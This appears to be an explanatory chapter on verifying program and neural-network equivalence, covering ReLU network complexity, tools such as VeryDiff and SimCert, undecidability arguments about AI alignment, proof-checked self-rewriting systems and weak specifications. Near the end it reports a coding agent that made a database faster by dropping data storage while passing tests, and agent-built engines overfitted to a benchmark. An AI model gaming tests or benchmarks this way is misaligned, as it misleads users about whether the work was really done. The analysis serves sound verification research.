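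With certificates, 90% of candidates passed the required checks, up from 55% without them, and the share that passed and were also more than 10% faster rose from 50% to 80%. All four figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests a small sample, and the comparison varied only settings for how the code runs on the chip. The finished GPU versions were about 14 and 24 times as fast as the originals.

A candidate can pass these checks without being equivalent to the original. Lean proofs establish that the GPU code processes each input exactly once, but tests compare the numerical results only on sample inputs. Further tests check that the results obey physical laws, such as the conservation of energy. The researchers also hid some test inputs from the search.

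## Comparing neural networks with each other and with a specification

Each kernel in the previous section carries out a step or two of a neural network, such as a matrix multiplication. The whole trained network is also a program. Its code is a short, fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and nearly all the rest is numbers, called weights, set during training. Networks with the same code can compute different functions if their weights differ, though even very different weights can produce the same function.

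### Two networks for the absolute value

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's values plus a constant. Both of these networks have a single hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output:

```
net_a(x):   return relu(x) + relu(-x)

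net_b(x):   return 2 * relu(x) - relu(x + 1) + relu(-x - 1) + 1
```

`net_a` returns the absolute value of x. In `net_b`, relu(x + 1) − relu(−x − 1) always equals x + 1, so the network returns 2·relu(x) − x, which is also the absolute value of x. Simpler changes to the weights also preserve the function, such as reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weight.

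As with earlier examples, rounding breaks the equivalence. For x = 10⁻²⁰ in double precision, `net_b` returns 0.

### Subtracting one network from the other

One can compare two networks with the same number of hidden layers by running them side by side as a single larger network and subtracting their outputs. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the larger network returns 0 on every input. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, used this to determine how hard it is to decide equivalence.

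An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. It works on the two networks combined into one. When the network has a single input, the graph of each hidden neuron's output is a straight line with one bend, where the neuron's input is 0. With several inputs, the output is linear on each side of a hyperplane.

1. It groups the neurons that bend in the same place.
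2. It adds up the changes of slope in each group. For one input, a × relu(w·x + b) changes slope by a × |w|. If a group's total is not 0, the difference bends there, so the networks are not equivalent.
3. If every total is 0, the difference is a straight line or a flat plane. For n inputs, n + 1 suitably chosen points then show whether it is 0 everywhere.

For `net_a` minus `net_b`, the changes at x = 0 are 1, 1 and −2, and the changes at x = −1 are 1 and −1. Both totals are 0, and both networks return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so they are equivalent.

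With two hidden layers, a neuron in the second layer can bend in many places, which depend on the first layer. Stargalla and colleagues proved that equivalence is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", that must all hold. For this clause, the first hidden layer computes the penalty

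relu(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂))

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the penalty is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. The whole network returns

relu(1/(n + 1) − sum of all penalties − sum of each input's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer)

The network returns 1/(n + 1) on any assignment that makes every clause true. The distances are needed because the inputs can be fractions. No assignment makes all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" true, but at x₁ = x₂ = ½ all four penalties are 0. The distances at that point add up to 1, which brings the output down to 0.

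If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network returns 0 everywhere. An input that is at least 1/(n + 1) away from both 0 and 1 in some variable loses at least 1/(n + 1) through the distances. Any other input is close to an assignment that breaks some clause, and the penalty for that clause is still at least 1/(n + 1). The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the network is equivalent to one that always returns 0.

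Equivalence of these networks is decidable for any number of layers. A neuron is active when its input is positive. Once we fix which neurons are active, both networks are linear functions, and linear programming can quickly determine whether they differ on the inputs that produce this activation pattern. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

### Agreement within a tolerance or on the top answer

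The second network is usually a compressed version of the first. Engineers prune a network by removing neurons or weights, or quantise it by storing the weights with fewer digits, so that it fits on a small device. Compression nearly always changes the function slightly, so verifiers check weaker relations than equality on a limited region of inputs.

Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε for every input in the region, not just for a sample of inputs. A classifier has one output for each class and chooses the class with the largest output. Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class.

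Neither ε-equivalence nor top-1 equivalence implies the other. If one network outputs 0.50 and 0.49 for two classes and another outputs 0.49 and 0.50, the outputs are close but the top classes differ. If the networks instead output 1 and 0 and 10 and 0, respectively, the top class is the same but the outputs are not close. Deciding either relation is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proved this for ε-equivalence, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved it for top-1 equivalence.

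### Bounding the difference directly

A verifier can avoid going through all the patterns by calculating a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. If it does this for each network separately, it loses the connection between them. Suppose that x lies between −100 and 100 and that matching neurons in the two networks compute relu(x) and relu(0.99x). The true difference is never more than 1. A standard method approximates each ReLU by a sloping band:

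relu(x) = 0.5x + 25 ± 25  and  relu(0.99x) = 0.495x + 24.75 ± 24.75

Subtracting the second from the first gives a range from −50 to 50.5, because the two error terms are independent and may add up.

Differential verification also tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. If matching neurons have values v₁ and v₂ and outgoing weights w₁ and w₂, then

w₁v₁ − w₂v₂ = w₁(v₁ − v₂) + (w₁ − w₂)v₂

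Both terms are small if the networks are similar. At a ReLU, the difference between the outputs lies between 0 and the difference between the inputs. In the example, the inputs differ by 0.01x, so the outputs differ by at most 1.

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber, Kern and colleagues built, uses this method. If its bound for the final difference is below ε, the networks are ε-equivalent on the region. Otherwise the tool looks for a counterexample, splits the region in half and repeats the check on each half. It is not guaranteed to finish.

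Tracking the difference made VeryDiff far more effective at proving ε-equivalence. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, it proved 352 cases with tracking and 23 without. Tracking did not help with top-1 equivalence, where VeryDiff proved 885 cases with it and 895 without. This is because the reference network's top class may score only slightly higher than the next, in which case even a tiny difference could change the answer.

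Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a third relation, which requires the same top class only where the reference network is confident. Classifiers usually turn their outputs into confidences with softmax. If the top class has confidence of at least δ, its output exceeds every other output by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 this margin is about 2.2, so small differences cannot change the top class. A user has to trust the reference network's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is wrong.

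The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier for single networks, which analysed each pair of networks as one combined network. The second network in each pair was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training.

| | Aircraft collision avoidance | Handwritten digits | Particle physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 | 16 |
| Hidden layers | several layers of 50 neurons | 2 layers of 100 neurons | 2 or 4 layers of 20 to 80 neurons |
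| Input region | ranges of flight situations | small changes to 100 images | up to 3 standard deviations around the average |
| Relation | ε-equivalence, ε = 0.05 | ε-equivalence, ε = 1 | same top class where confident |
| Cases | 306 | 701 | 1,600 |
| Proved by VeryDiff | 150 | 352 | 77 |
| Proved by α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 | 18 |

Many of the unproved cases were false. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 153 of the collision-avoidance cases, which left three undecided, and for 1,427 of the particle-physics cases. For the digits, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff. In this comparison, α,β-CROWN ran on a single processor core, although it normally uses a GPU.

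The input regions for the digits were small. Either every pixel could change by 3 to 6 brightness levels, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed. The particle-physics regions covered much more of the input the networks might receive, but those networks were tiny. VeryDiff took 300 seconds to compare two of them at a confidence of 0.9, and these had two layers of 20 neurons each before pruning. Deeper networks and larger changes to the weights make the bounds looser.

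These proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues note that no available tool for checking network equivalence comes with a proper argument that rounding cannot invalidate its results.

### Agreement on most inputs

A compressed network may fail a worst-case check because of a few rare inputs. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead certifies that its outputs differ from the original network's by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the inputs in a region. SimCert first tracks the difference between the networks, much as VeryDiff does, to find two linear functions of the input that bound this difference from above and below. It then calculates how often these bounds can exceed ε if the inputs are random and independent.

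The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality. If a random quantity has variance σ² and is never more than M away from its average, the probability that it exceeds the average by t or more is at most

e^(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values. For M = 1, σ² = 0.01 and t = 0.5, Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of about 49% and Hoeffding's gives about 88%. Bernstein's tighter bound is useful here because the difference between a network and its compressed version usually has a small variance.

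Li and colleagues tested SimCert on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs and five layers of 2,048 neurons. They changed 30 random pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1, and calculated how large the changes could be before the guarantee failed.

| Share pruned | ε | Guarantee for all inputs | 99.99% of inputs, PROVEN | 99.99% of inputs, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
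| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up 0.01% of the inputs therefore increased the permitted change by only 9 to 20%. Random testing can support a similar claim. By the formula in the section on testing, if two networks agree on about 46,000 random inputs, we can be 99% confident that they agree on at least 99.99% of all inputs. SimCert has the advantage that its result follows from the weights rather than from a random sample.

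### Recurrent networks

The networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network reads a text of any length, one symbol at a time, and updates a list of numbers called its state. When used as a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, including a symbol that ends the text. Two such networks are equivalent if they assign the same probability to every text.

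Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved that this is undecidable for networks that use ReLU and have fractions as weights. The proof builds on a 1995 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who showed that a recurrent network can simulate any program because a single number can hold an entire stack. One writes the stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. If s is the stack, then

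- the top symbol is 4s − 2, cut off below at 0 and above at 1
- pushing b gives s/4 + (2b + 1)/4
- popping gives 4s − (2 × top + 1)

A network can compute all of this, since relu(v) − relu(v − 1) limits v to between 0 and 1. Two stacks can imitate the memory of any computer, with each stack holding the contents on one side of the current position.

For any program M, Chen and colleagues then construct a network that carries out one step of M for each symbol it reads. The network uses one ordinary symbol, "a", and an end symbol. While M runs, the network gives each a probability of ½. If M halts, the probabilities at that step become about 0.27 for "a" and 0.73 for the end symbol. The network is therefore equivalent to one that always returns ½ if M never halts, and not otherwise, so an algorithm for equivalence would solve the halting problem. The length of the text limits how many steps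 of M the network carries out, just as x does in `alarm`.

Equivalence can remain undecidable when one of the networks is replaced with a simpler model. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proved this for deciding whether a recurrent network matches a given probabilistic automaton, even one with a single state. Limiting the comparison to texts up to a given length makes the problem decidable, but solving it can take time exponential in the number of digits needed to write that length.

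The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision, because every push adds two binary digits to the state. A recurrent network with fixed precision has finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton, and the merging algorithm could in principle compare two such networks. But a network of 100 neurons with 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states, about 10⁴⁸¹.

### Transformers

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text. For each position, attention scores the others and averages their values, weighted by score. Whether the equivalence of two transformers is decidable depends on how one idealises this step.

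With unique hard attention, each position copies the value from the single position with the highest score. Such a transformer can be translated into a finite automaton, so equivalence is decidable, but the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proved that verifying these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. Exponential memory is enough because a search through the automaton can generate states as needed and store only the current one.

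If a transformer's arithmetic is exact, attention that takes real averages makes it more powerful, because it can then count. Counting is enough to check the complete record of a computation. Some machines have two counters, which they can raise, lower and compare with 0. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide whether any given machine of this kind halts. If a text lists such a machine's steps in order, a counter's value at any point is the number of raises so far minus the number of lowerings. Comparing how often the machine has entered and left each instruction shows which one it has reached. A transformer can therefore accept exactly the correct records of halting runs, and it is equivalent to one that rejects everything if and only if the machine never halts.

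Real transformers have fixed precision and usually a maximum text length, called the context length. A fixed context length makes equivalence decidable because only finitely many texts fit within it. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols. Fixed precision can restore decidability even when text length is unlimited. In 2024, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* showed this for the question of whether a transformer accepts at least one text, though deciding this can still take at least exponential time.

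### Checking a readable program instead

One can verify a short program that does the same job as a network instead of analyzing the network's weights. Researchers have long extracted finite automata, which are easy to compare, from trained recurrent networks. But a proof about the automaton applies to the network only if the two are equivalent, and Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that no algorithm can always check this. Extraction methods therefore usually compare the two on samples.

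For transformers, a suitable language is C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. Its programs count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition and compare the counts. A compiler can turn them into transformers, so one can start from the program instead of extracting it. This program checks whether brackets are balanced:

```
balanced:   opens  = number of "(" so far
            closes = number of ")" so far
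            bad    = number of positions so far where closes > opens
            accept if opens == closes and bad == 0 at the end
```

A faster version might check the condition only at closing brackets and count the failures as `bad2`. The counts can differ. On "))(" the first program ends with bad = 3 and the second with bad2 = 2. To prove that the two versions accept the same texts, we can treat each as a loop that reads one symbol per round and use this coupling invariant:

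- opens and closes are the same in both programs, and bad ≥ bad2
- if bad2 = 0, then bad = 0 and closes ≤ opens

An opening bracket cannot make closes exceed opens. If a closing bracket makes closes exceed opens, both failure counts go up. Every round therefore preserves the invariant, and at the end bad is 0 exactly when bad2 is 0.

In 2026, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* automated such checks by translating C-RASP into Lustre, a language for control software with well-developed verification tools based on SMT solvers. The paper also presents a way to learn C-RASP programs from examples, so that people can verify the learned program directly. The tools cannot settle every case, because C-RASP can also check the records of two-counter machines, which makes equivalence undecidable. A proof about a learned C-RASP program also does not apply to an ordinary transformer trained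 on the same examples.

### When there is no reference program

Engineers trained the collision-avoidance networks to replace large tables of precomputed advice, so the tables can serve as a reference. Most networks have no such reference. People train a network to recognise handwritten digits because nobody can write a program that defines which images show a 3. Comparing a compressed network with the original can show that compression changed its outputs little, but not that the original was correct.

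Verifiers then check narrower properties. In the annual neural network verification competition, each task consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A typical condition is robustness, which requires that small changes to a given image never change the network's answer. According to Teuber and colleagues, α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool in 2024, and Marabou was the fastest that did not use a GPU. The competition's tasks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. It is far larger than the networks VeryDiff compared, but the tasks concern only small changes to individual images.

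A robustness proof does not show that the answer is correct. If a network labels a 3 as an 8 and does the same for every slightly changed version, the proof still succeeds. The proof also does not cover a new image unless that image lies within one of the checked regions. Conditions can cover larger regions where people can state a rule, such as that a collision-avoidance network must not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away. Nobody has a formula that separates all acceptable answers from unacceptable ones for a network that answers questions in ordinary language, or a formula for broader goals such as alignment. Without such a formula or a reference program, a verifier has nothing to check the network against.

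## What undecidability does and does not limit in verifying AI and its code

Rice's theorem makes every non-trivial property of what a program computes undecidable. If alignment is such a property, no method can correctly judge the alignment of every possible AI system. A proof about a particular system may still be possible, so the theorem does not support the claim, made in several papers, that nobody could verify an AI system's alignment even with a precise definition of acceptable behaviour. The harder problem is often to state what the proof should establish.

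### Arguments from undecidability

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to the question of whether an AI system would harm people. A program that runs another program M on an input w and then does something harmful is harmful exactly when M halts on w, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is harmful.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that we already have a judge, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. The judge accepts at least one output for every input and rejects at least one output for some input. A model is aligned if the judge accepts all its outputs. The paper concludes that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. One of its arguments uses a model that works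 like `contrary` in the halting proof. Given any supposed verifier, the model runs that verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, is more cautious. Fox assumes that intelligent machines are physical devices that can compute only what an ordinary computer could, given enough time and memory. But Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an algorithm can decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding these traits may be possible.

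Rice's theorem does not cover properties on which equivalent programs can differ, such as "replies within a minute". Some of these properties are still undecidable, such as whether a program ever runs a particular line of its code. That line could come right after "run M on w", in which case it would run only if M halts on w.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the strongest claims. It defines a general AI as a program that can compute anything computable and can rewrite itself without restriction. It concludes that any algorithm for certifying the safety of such systems will sometimes make a mistake, miss a safe system or take too long. It also concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next rewrite, and that having a second AI supervise the first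 cannot solve the problem.

### Judging every program and proving something about one

Melo and colleagues stress that their result concerns arbitrary models. A particular system may still be provably aligned, just as `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` are provably equivalent.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. One can still prove useful facts about an unpredictable program. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every M and w, whether `alarm` ever returns 1, but one can easily prove that any value it returns is 0 or 1.

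Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any single finite machine, though checking it may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita objects instead that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety condition holds on all finite machines. This follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can list all the logical formulas that are true in every finite structure. But people who deploy a system need a guarantee only for the machines they use, and for some programs, a proof by induction does cover machines of every size.

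Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems says that if a checker sees a system's outputs on only finitely many inputs, the system can pass the check and still break the requirement on other inputs, as `impostor` does. The paper also claims that any checker that finishes must have this weakness, because it cannot inspect infinitely many outputs. That is true of testing, but a checker that reads a proof about the code does not need to inspect the outputs one by one.

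The argument against supervision has the same flaw. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations, and that an equally capable one would itself need a supervisor. But checking a proof takes much less ability than finding it. Lean's kernel, for example, can check proofs written by the most capable models even though it cannot find difficult proofs itself.

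### Systems that rewrite themselves

According to Gumbau Mezquita, an algorithm can certify that a system will remain safe only once the system has stopped changing the function it computes. The paper's theorem does not support this conclusion. Suppose the requirement is to return at least x for every input x, and that each new version of a program g comes from this rule:

```
upgrade(g):   define new(x):   if g(0) <= g(1): return g(x) + 1
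                               otherwise:       return 0
              return new
```

The theorem applies to this rule, so no algorithm can decide, for every g, whether g and its upgrade both meet the requirement or both fail it. The two can differ. A program that returns 5 for input 0 and x for every other input x meets the requirement, but its upgrade, which always returns 0, does not.

But if the first version returns x, the later versions return x + 1, x + 2 and so on. Every version computes a different function, and induction proves that all of them meet the requirement.

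### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

Proof-carrying code requires whoever supplies a program to also supply a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the program. As with `compare`, a sound checker never accepts an incorrect program but may reject a correct one, so the approach is consistent with Rice's theorem.

The rule's drawback is that it rejects some correct programs. Some have no proof from the chosen axioms, and for others nobody has found one. Gumbau Mezquita adds that some proofs may be too long for the checker to accept.

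If the specification is a total reference program, the rule always accepts that program because it is trivially equivalent to itself. Users can therefore still compute the function when the rule rejects another program, and they lose at most a faster version.

Requiring a proof that the program always halts excludes some functions. A computer can list all programs that have such a proof. Let d be the program that takes a number n, runs the n-th program in the list on n, and adds 1 to the result. Then d always halts, but it computes a different function from every program in the list, so the requirement excludes d and every program equivalent to it.

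A system that rewrites itself can follow the same rule, adopting a new version only if it comes with an accepted proof. If the first version meets the specification, every later version does too, however much the function it computes changes. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting rewrites can put a system outside the theorem's scope, but that doing so limits its capacity for self-improvement. A system that waits for each proof check also loses time.

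The system must not be able to replace the checker with a faulty one. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents the system from simply proving that a new checker with the same axioms is sound. The easiest solution is to keep the checker where the system cannot change it.

### Alignment by construction

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. In the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they note that this approach fits Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's call for provably safe systems.

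They also want every system to halt. A network with a fixed number of layers halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may not halt, so they suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Halting makes alignment decidable for inputs of fixed length, but trying all inputs of L bits takes 2ᴸ runs. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the outputs:

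```
guarded(x):   y = model(x)
              if judge(x, y): return y
              otherwise:      return a default answer that the judge accepts
```

Every output of `guarded` satisfies the judge, so `guarded` is aligned by that definition, regardless of how the model works. If the model was already aligned, `guarded` computes the same function as the model and only takes longer.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that systems verifiable in this way are no longer general. The program d shows that a guarantee of halting does exclude something, but the loss need not matter in practice. Melo and colleagues mention 2⁸⁰ steps as a reasonable limit, and a computer running a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to reach it. Gumbau Mezquita's definition of generality is also unusually strict. A language model with fixed precision and a fixed context length does not meet it, however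 many tasks it can do.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a system after a set time reduces what it can do, and lower limits reduce it further. Defining the judge is a bigger obstacle, and they call it the main difficulty in practice. For open-ended questions, a strict judge would replace many good answers with the default, and a lenient one would let bad answers through.

The judge also has to consider sequences of actions. If it approves any single payment below $100, an agent can make a thousand such payments.

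### Requirements missing from the specification

A proof covers only the requirements in its specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The new version passed its tests but was useless.

An equivalence proof could miss such a change too. Suppose the original database writes every record to disk, and a faster version keeps records only in memory. If "output" means the replies to queries while the database is running, the two programs are equivalent. They differ only if the definition of output also covers what happens after a restart or power failure.

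A specification can also be correct but too weak. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean, passed its test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. The result is called lean-zip. Lorica describes the central property as follows:

decompress(compress(x)) = x  for all data x

This property alone does not guarantee any compression. It also holds if both programs return their input unchanged.

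Adding the requirement that existing zlib software can read the compressed files would rule out returning the input unchanged. But zlib's format allows uncompressed data, so a program that never saves any space could still pass.

No lossless compressor could meet a requirement that every output be shorter than its input. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter outputs, so at least two inputs would share an output, and decompression could not recover both.

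Developers therefore measure file size and speed separately. AI agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip, and each change had to keep the proof valid. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

Speed measurements can mislead even when the results are correct. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine that AI agents generated and formally verified. Its developers reported that it was 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines, Umbra and DuckDB. On one computer, Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to answer the benchmark's 22 queries, and just reading the necessary data from memory takes about 280 milliseconds, so no ordinary method could be 22 times as fast.

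Most of the gain came from data structures that the agents designed for individual queries and the engine built in advance. Without this preparation, the engine was only about three times as fast, and its code relied on how the benchmark generates its data. The generator numbers orders from 1 to 7, then 32 to 39, then 64 to 71, and so on, so the code could calculate an order's position instead of searching for it. The code checks its assumptions about the data, but the speedup is little evidence of how fast the engine would be on other data.

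### Translating words into Lean

A reference program is already precise, but many other specifications start out in ordinary language, and translating them into Lean can change their meaning. *AIProver* (2026) points out that written theorems often leave assumptions unstated, so a model must fill them in and gets no signal if they are wrong.

Xena gives this example of a faulty translation of Fermat's Last Theorem:

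for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3:  aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

A mistranslation is harder to notice if the translated statement is true. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the following. A text defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so in the translation n is 0 and r is 1. Lean therefore accepts a theorem about a number that the text never properly defined.

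A Lean proof does not necessarily confirm the written proof it came from. If a model is judged only on whether Lean accepts some proof of the theorem, it can replace a faulty argument with a correct one. GPT-6 Astra did this with a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the model's Lean proof was correct.

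Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct.

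This kind of mismatch matters less for checking programs, since a correct proof can settle whether two programs are equivalent without following a particular written argument. A mistranslated theorem is a bigger problem, because its proof may establish nothing about the programs.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm, even one that could solve the halting problem, can always tell whether a definition like the one above refers to an existing number. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a translator that handles every text correctly. A translator could still be reliable if it sometimes declined to translate.

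Xena's post, which appeared a month later, treats faithful translation as something people can check case by case. A Lean expert can usually tell whether a formal statement matches the written one. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem, although OpenAI never said it did.

Some statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The author considers the successful proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

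AI reviewers have not been a reliable substitute for human experts. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as translated, but one user could not find any translation without a fatal error.

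Another existing method, listed in *LeanSide* (2026), is to test whether several formal versions of a statement are equivalent. This can reveal a mistake in one version, but not a misreading that all of them share.
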